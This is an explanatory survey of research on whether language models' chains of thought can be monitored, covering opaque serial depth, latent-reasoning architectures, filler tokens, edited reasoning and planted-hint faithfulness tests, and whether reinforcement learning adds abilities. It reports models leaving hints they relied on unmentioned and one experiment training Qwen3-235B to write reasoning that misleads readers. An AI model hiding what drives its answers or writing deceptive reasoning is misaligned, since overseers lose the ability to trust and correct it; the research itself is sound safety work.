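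For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth at the maximum input length is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Longer inputs hardly matter. If $T$ is the number of tokens, the bound for the smallest model is

$$4370+8\log_2 T$$

so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. These are upper bounds because finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is too hard in practice.

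Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, changed the definition so that one gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values. With these more powerful gates, their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half the earlier one. Depths are therefore comparable only under the same definition. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, lists of $d$ numbers at each position and an input of $S$ tokens, their approximate formula is

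$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

For the small OLMo 2 model, with 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers, an input of 4,096 tokens gives 16 × (44 + 12 + 17) = 1,168.

They also count tokens as readable only if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images. Developers may not add tokens that have no meaning to people, or modify the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it garbles the chain of thought. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a person may not be able to follow it.

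Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sheffield and colleagues found none with an ordinary chain of thought that exceeded 17,000. Depth has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If that number grows with the square root of training computation, and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of

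$$5^{1/8}\approx1.22$$

each year, and so double every three to four years.

Two models stand out for reasons that show the limits of the depth measure. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. This procedure has no learned parameters and can't do any dangerous reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues consider its effect on the depth a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a form of attention that updates a running state. They find depth from this source somewhat concerning, though less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

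### Reasoning in hidden states and invented tokens

A standard transformer can send results from its top layer back to the bottom only by writing tokens. Long serial reasoning must therefore pass through the chain of thought, where a person or another model can monitor it. Several newer designs add another way to send results back or change what the tokens mean.

The simplest method is Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. Instead of choosing a token, the model uses the list of numbers from its top layer as its next input. This list, called a hidden state, can hold far more information than a token. In the small OLMo 2 model, it would take up 32,768 bits (2,048 numbers of 16 bits each), compared with about 17 for a token. Training gradually replaces written steps with hidden states. Because the model writes nothing between these steps, Sheffield and colleagues calculate that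 1,000 of them would make its opaque serial depth 1,000 times that of a single pass. However, Ramji and colleagues report that methods using continuous states perform worse than written reasoning.

Their own method, abstract chain of thought, keeps separate tokens but gives the model 64 new ones with no prior meaning. At first the model sees a problem, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. It can use the written solution when processing the new tokens but not when producing the answer, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens. The model then learns to generate these tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good responses.

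The table compares Qwen3-8B after this training with the same model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary written reasoning. Token counts are averages per question.

| Benchmark | Written reasoning: score | Tokens | Abstract tokens: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
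| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model kept nearly all its accuracy with less than a tenth of the tokens. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model probably still did much of its reasoning in words on these problems, the hardest math problems in the table. Ramji and colleagues capped the abstract sequence at 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text in the response.

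Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, let the model go on writing ordinary text while the hidden state travels alongside it. If $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the latest token and $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer state that produced it, the next input is

$$W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the processed hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each generated token.

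Training is harder because each input depends on the previous output, so the model can't learn from all positions in a text at once, as a standard transformer does. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times, each time passing the hidden states one position along. They train the model normally for the first 75% of the schedule and add these extra passes only near the end. With only two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches, but using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

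The tested models have 1 billion parameters. The table shows scores after instruction tuning for a model trained on 400 billion tokens, with about 1.5 times the usual computation, and for two ordinary transformers.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
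| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The first two rows use the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the feedback. The feedback moved the model ahead of the trillion-token model on both mathematics benchmarks, but not on coding. The gains were less regular in other runs. In a version with less of the extra training, switching on the feedback lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.0% to 45.4%, and before instruction tuning it did not consistently improve results on that benchmark. The feedback made little difference on instruction-following and creative-writing benchmarks.

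Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the hidden state carried some intermediate results. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the tuning examples came from models that had to write out each step.

A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can perform about $T\times L$ layers of computation in sequence, with or without the feedback. In an ordinary transformer, a computation that long has to pass through the written tokens, while in the full-bandwidth version it can stay in the hidden states throughout. By the measure of Sheffield and colleagues, the opaque depth therefore grows from that of one pass to that of the entire output, even though the model still writes readable text. Likewise, external memory would add opaque depth if it stored hidden states, but not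 if it stored text notes.

Standard transformers must write down long reasoning because of their architecture, not because they predict tokens. Full-bandwidth transformers also produce one token at a time, and their training uses the ordinary next-token loss at every pass. Nobody has shown in these experiments that such designs outperform written reasoning in large models.

### The depth of GPT-6 Astra

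In September, Fortune (2026) covered a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. Fortune said part of the model's chain of thought was no longer in natural language, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, disagreed. Repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary extra layers do, but doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

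Looping also raises opaque depth much less than Coconut does if the number of loops is small. A model that runs all its layers twice for each token doubles its depth, but it still has to write a token before it can continue. Sheffield and colleagues warn that opaque depth would grow with the length of the text if different loops shared the information that attention stores for earlier tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X to the reports. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't turn that ratio into a number of steps, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture. According to Fortune, he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping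 to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Even doubling a model's depth could make a noticeable difference. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They also cite OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Greater depth may have contributed, but they say the cause is unclear.

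If they are right about the models before Astra, added depth can't explain why the horizon without written reasoning kept doubling every year or so. GPT-5.5 would have had roughly as many sequential steps per pass as GPT-4, so its longer horizon would have to come from what it learned to do with those steps in training.

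## Filler tokens, altered steps and planted hints: whether the content of the reasoning matters

Written reasoning could improve a model's answers in two ways. It stores intermediate results, such as the carried 1 in 29 + 57, that the model can use in later steps. Each token also gives the network another position at which to compute, which might help even if the token means nothing. The content of the reasoning matters only for the first, so if the gain comes from the extra positions, a row of dots should work nearly as well.

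The proofs about permutations show that some tasks require written results, but not that the tasks people give to reasoning models do. To find out, researchers have replaced the reasoning with meaningless tokens or altered it. They have also planted hints in questions to see whether they are mentioned in the reasoning, which tests faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer.

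### More width, the same depth

In a filler experiment, the researcher puts meaningless tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, after each question and then asks the model to answer immediately. The tokens are the same for every question, so they can't contain intermediate results.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, describe the extra positions as additional space for computation. Since each position can draw on itself and all earlier ones, a text of $T$ tokens has $T(T+1)/2$ connections in each attention operation, and adding $M$ fillers raises this to

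$$\frac{(T+M)(T+M+1)}{2}$$

For a question of 50 tokens, 100 fillers increase the number of connections from 1,275 to 11,325.

The fillers are all there from the start, so the network processes them in parallel. Layer 6 at one filler can use what layer 5 computed at the previous one, but layer 1 can't, so the fillers don't give the network more steps in sequence as written steps do.

A circuit that simulates the transformer likewise becomes larger with fillers but not deeper. If theorists are right that fixed-depth circuits can't compose ever longer lists of S5 permutations, fillers can't help a fixed network do so. Fillers could help with work that splits into separate parts, such as looking up two facts.

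Having the model write the fillers itself doesn't change the depth, as long as it always writes the same ones, because a token that was certain in advance carries no result back to the first layer of the network. If the model could choose between fillers, it could encode results in its choice, and the fillers would no longer be meaningless.

### Which models gain from fillers

Early tests suggested that ordinary models couldn't use filler tokens. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' chains of thought with dots in 2023 and found that the dots didn't help. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only after training on written reasoning for the same task, broken into steps that could run in parallel.

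Some recent models benefit from filler tokens without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require three facts in a row. Jang and colleagues tested smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and saw gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The smallest model gained the most. But with more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the rate of guessing among four options.

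Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers, solving arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, and counting variables in code. Where possible, they wrote the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's response themselves, so that the model could only complete the answer. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and the digits of pi, and found gains of up to 13 points. The table shows results for four of the models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler.

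| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is probably inflated. Researchers can't write the start of the model's responses through its interface, and it reasoned in words about 90% of the time despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, which tends to leave the easier problems.

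Some results fit the idea that fillers let a model do more computation on the question. When the filler was the word "pause", Opus 4.5 got 80.7% of multiplications right with the fillers after the question and 73.4% with them before it, where the computation at the fillers couldn't use the question. Without fillers, it got 71.8%.

The choice of filler matters too, not only the number of positions it adds. With animal names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost 0% because the model abandoned the short answer format. In another test, Qwen3-235B multiplied correctly 57.3% of the time without fillers and 60.9% with them. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers from drawing on anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have used those blocked positions to work on the question, so a gain from fillers doesn't prove extra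 reasoning. Part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention.

Training didn't strengthen the effect either. After reinforcement learning that let Qwen3-235B write its own fillers, the model multiplied correctly 73.6% of the time with fillers and 73.2% without, a difference that may be due to chance. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's fillers gave no benefit, as one would expect if fillers help because of something that happens inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from fillers are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

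### Numbers inside the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for direct evidence of what happens at the filler positions. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose weights are public, on questions with a clear intermediate value. One asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93. Fillers raised DeepSeek's accuracy on questions of this type from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, they raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi's from 18.4% to 36.4%. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

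The researchers read the hidden values with a method called the logit lens, which takes the list of numbers at a middle layer and converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. On the questions with two facts, the first number (such as 74 for tungsten) was easiest to read at the first few dots, and the second (such as 6 for carbon) at later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to add them.

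Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the values that can be read at the filler positions to produce its answer, and found that it does. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, ran the model on both, and copied what attention had stored at the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the question they had copied from rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In a similar test on questions with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all the fillers.

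They also compared the equation task with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots, the same layer-by-layer sequence was spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is a visual comparison on a single task, but the results are what one would expect from the architecture.

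The two explanations overlap, because extra positions help in these tasks by holding intermediate results, as written steps do. However, only the remaining layers can use hidden results.

### Models trained on another maze's reasoning

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on reasoning that belonged to a different problem. The group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid because a program can check every step of a solution. The written reasoning came from A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the cell with the lowest value of

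$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from $n$ to the goal. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, and 7 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a value of 5 + 9 = 14. The log of an A* search, called a trace, records each cell the search adds to its list and each cell it has finished with.

They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 mazes. They trained one model to give only the path, one to write the correct trace first, and one on data that paired each maze with the trace of a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

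| Training data | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 11.7% |

None of the swapped model's traces was valid for its maze, yet the model did slightly better than the one trained on correct traces. When the two were trained on a second set of mazes, which had loops, the swapped model reached 95.4% accuracy on the cave-like mazes and the correct-trace model reached 62.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-trace model's accuracy on mazes like those in the second set from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came after a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

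For these models, the benefit can't come from correct intermediate results, but it is less clear where it does come from. The swapped traces may work as fillers that the model has learned to use. Or learning to predict the traces may have taught the network something about grids and paths that stays in its weights, whether or not it later writes a trace. The accuracy figures don't separate these possibilities. Retraining the model to answer without traces, as Nye and colleagues did with addition, would be one way to do so. Even without a trace, though, the model works out its answer one move at a time, because the path itself is a list of moves.

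Mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. That is plausible, but there may be a simpler explanation. A model that learns from the mixture will go wrong if it relies on a trace that belongs to another maze, but it can't learn to ignore its traces without losing the help of the correct ones.

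A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), uses the maze results to argue against treating intermediate tokens as thinking. The experiments show that useful traces needn't be valid reasoning, but not that this is generally true of large reasoning models, which learn to write traces in ordinary language for many kinds of problem. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-8B, but again on maze traces that they supplied.

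### Edits to a model's own steps

A more direct test for reasoning models is to change their reasoning partway through and let them continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models, cutting them off at one of five points. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved.

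In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. If the number is $n$, then

$$500+n=9n-12$$

and $n$ is 64. The researchers made seven kinds of change to chains like the one for this problem. They inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, for example, or replaced the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and checked whether at least five gave the right answer.

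In most settings the models recovered almost every time. Larger models did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. But recovery took extra reasoning, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the chain by more than 200%. The models often responded to these insertions with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" before correcting their reasoning.

Paraphrasing was more of a problem, even though it kept the meaning. When another model reworded the whole chain up to that point, accuracy fell. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote shorter continuations. Since the steps were the same, the wording must have affected how the models continued.

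The recoveries don't show that the content is unimportant. The models had enough room to detect the problem and redo the work, and the longer chains suggest that they did. Chains of thought are also repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes deleting or replacing single steps while leaving the others in place, and attributes the models' recovery to this redundancy.

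Changing a model's reasoning can also steer it to a different answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue as if it had written the hint itself. The question stayed the same, so any systematic change in the answer had to come from the inserted text. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't disclose this when asked.

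### Hints that go unmentioned

It is hard to tell whether a chain of thought reports the real causes of an answer, because those causes are usually unknown. Researchers can introduce a cause themselves by planting a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when a researcher adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Only the hint has changed, so it presumably caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

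Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models in this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Brauer and colleagues, when the models relied on a hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time in many settings and considerably more often in others. Zaman and Srivastava also tested three smaller models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). At least 80% of these models' chains of thought left out the hint, and nearly all did when it was hidden in formatting, such as black squares next to the suggested option.

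Such results matter because people use chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated chains of thought as a way to interpret a model. It argues that the written reasoning often differs from the model's real decision process.

Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out isn't the same as misreporting it. A network computes many things in parallel, and any short text about them has to be selective. They tested this by sampling many chains of thought for each question and calculating the probability that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint:

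$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% at $k=16$, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped when the hints were in the formatting.

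The rise with $k$ is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model mentions the hint in one chain out of ten, at least one of 16 independent chains will mention it about 81% of the time, but someone who reads a single chain still has only a 10% chance of seeing it mentioned.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is more convincing. They used mediation analysis, which separates a hint's effect through the chain of thought from its direct effect. Part of the effect went through chains that never mentioned the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion can lead a model to generate arguments for option B, which then influence the answer. But in most cases the chain wasn't essential. When they replaced these chains with three dots, the smaller Llama model changed its answer in roughly 20–40% of cases with the professor hint, and the other two models mostly in fewer than 20%.

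Planted hints also exaggerate how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) used no hints and found that models still gave reasons that didn't match how they reached their answers, but at relatively low rates. Hint-based tests may be getting harder to use, too. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than earlier models, though the post concludes that the method is still useful.

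Developers could make the problem worse through training. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving school mathematics problems with reasoning that misled a base model. Qwen3-235B learned to write the correct answer early, add a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the earlier answer, so the text was useful to the model but misleading to anyone who trusted the conclusion of the reasoning.

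### When the answer depends on the written steps

A model can use the hint "the answer is B" without writing anything down. METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes a test that gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. A standard transformer has to write down long reasoning, so its use of a clue that requires such reasoning shows in the text.

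Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured when reasoning models settle on an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the much harder GPQA-Diamond. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's hidden states, predicted the answer from the states so far.
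- In forced answering, they cut the chain off and asked the model to choose immediately.
- A monitor, in this case another language model, read the text and judged whether it pointed to an answer yet.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate almost from the beginning, long before the monitor was. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

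Boppana and colleagues measure the difference as the gap between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions that model's text lagged behind its hidden states. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

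Remarks that signal a change of mind are more informative than other parts of the text. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout as when it wasn't. On a question about Python, the model's reasoning first favoured the answer for version 2, then stated that the question was about version 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. In general, though, Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after changes in the hidden states.

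Much of the text is also unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the hard questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy.

The right explanation of chain of thought therefore depends on the task. Content matters most when each step depends on the previous result and there are too many steps for a single pass, as in composing a long list of permutations. Fillers can't replace written results there. Extra positions can help when the model is already close to solving the problem in one pass, as with four-digit multiplication or adding a number to a numerical fact. For simple recall, a large model may need neither written results nor extra positions, and its chain of thought can be mostly text written after the answer is settled. The maze models are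 harder to fit into these categories, because swapped traces helped them a great deal without supplying any correct results.

A chain of thought can thus contribute to an answer without fully reporting what produced it. It is most reliable as evidence for steps that the model couldn't have carried out without writing them down, and least reliable for influences that take little or no computation to use, such as a professor's opinion. GPT-5.5 can do the equivalent of about three minutes of human work without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may also be unreliable for more complex influences.

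## DeepSeek-R1: whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 and an experimental version called R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model examples of long reasoning before they train it to reason for itself, but R1-Zero got none. DeepSeek gave a base model problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right. During training, the model's chains of thought grew longer and its scores rose sharply.

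*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on both models, presents this as a model developing its own problem-solving strategies. Other researchers suspect that the base model could already solve such problems, though only rarely. If they are right, next-token prediction had already produced the ability. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says R1 has been "quite influential", and many experiments in this dispute use its training method.

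### Sixteen answers to each question

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

A program then scored every response by fixed rules, giving equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. It checked answers against the known result or, for code, by running tests. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

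The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question. If the $G$ responses earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring format, and 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

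The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep R1-Zero close to the base model. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several responses and took the most common answer. The average response grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy and length both jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

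R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero is the better test of what reinforcement learning does alone because it was not first trained on such examples.

### Judging a token by where it leads

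Apart from the limits on update size, pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the weights in similar ways. For a single token, the two updates follow

$$\nabla_\theta\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights. In the first, the token $x_t$ comes from existing text, and training always makes it more likely. In the second, the token $o_{i,t}$ comes from the model's own response to question $q$, and the advantage decides whether it becomes more or less likely.

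In pretraining, the model learns how often writers put the word "wait" after an equation. This is probably rare, since published solutions tend to leave out false starts. In reinforcement learning, the word becomes more likely if responses that contain it tend to reach correct answers. The model still outputs a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities no longer estimate how existing text continues, though traces of the pretraining objective remain.

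Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a wrong step in a response that reaches the correct answer also becomes more likely. The model learns only from responses it has produced, so it is unclear how it could learn a solution it never samples.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The formula is the same as for faithful@k, except that $n$ counts a model's answers to a problem and $c$ counts the correct ones:

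$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

with the average taken over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With four answers of which one is correct, for instance, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is about 99%, because

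$$1-0.98^{256}\approx0.994$$

Now suppose a trained model always solves the same 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. More attempts don't raise its score, and the base model overtakes it at 80 attempts. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve some problems that the trained model can't.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, coding and image-based problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

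| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model solved fewer problems than the base model in 256 attempts, even on its training set. On AIME 2024, another trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 problems, and the base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no new ones. Models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of their base models at every number of attempts $k$.

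The overlap isn't complete, though. In a batch of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its base model didn't. Three of the six training algorithms in the study matched or slightly outperformed the base model at pass@256 on the new mathematics problems. The finding that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's reasoning is based on 16 responses to each of two problems. The study also didn't include R1-Zero, which is much larger than any of the models tested.

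Later papers have found the same basic pattern. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 on six benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.6% while pass@64 stayed at 77.4%, and the first calculation in its solutions became much less varied. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen3-14B did worse than its base model at 64 attempts and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. That test had only 30 problems, so each counted for 3.3 percentage points.

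The drop in performance at large $k$ may come from the specific algorithm rather than from reinforcement learning in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often a small model solved each problem during training. GRPO pushed these success rates towards 0 or 1, as in the 80% example, while a different objective kept them spread out. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also interprets the crossing of the curves as a sign that training has shifted success from some problems to others, not as a sign that the base model's ability limits what training can achieve.

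### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can score well on pass@k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of solving any given problem in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On AIME 2024, they found a valid chain of thought for five of six such questions that the base model had solved, and for four of six that the trained model had solved. The counts are small, but they rule out that the base model was only guessing.

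Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied this check on a large scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model judged each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning.

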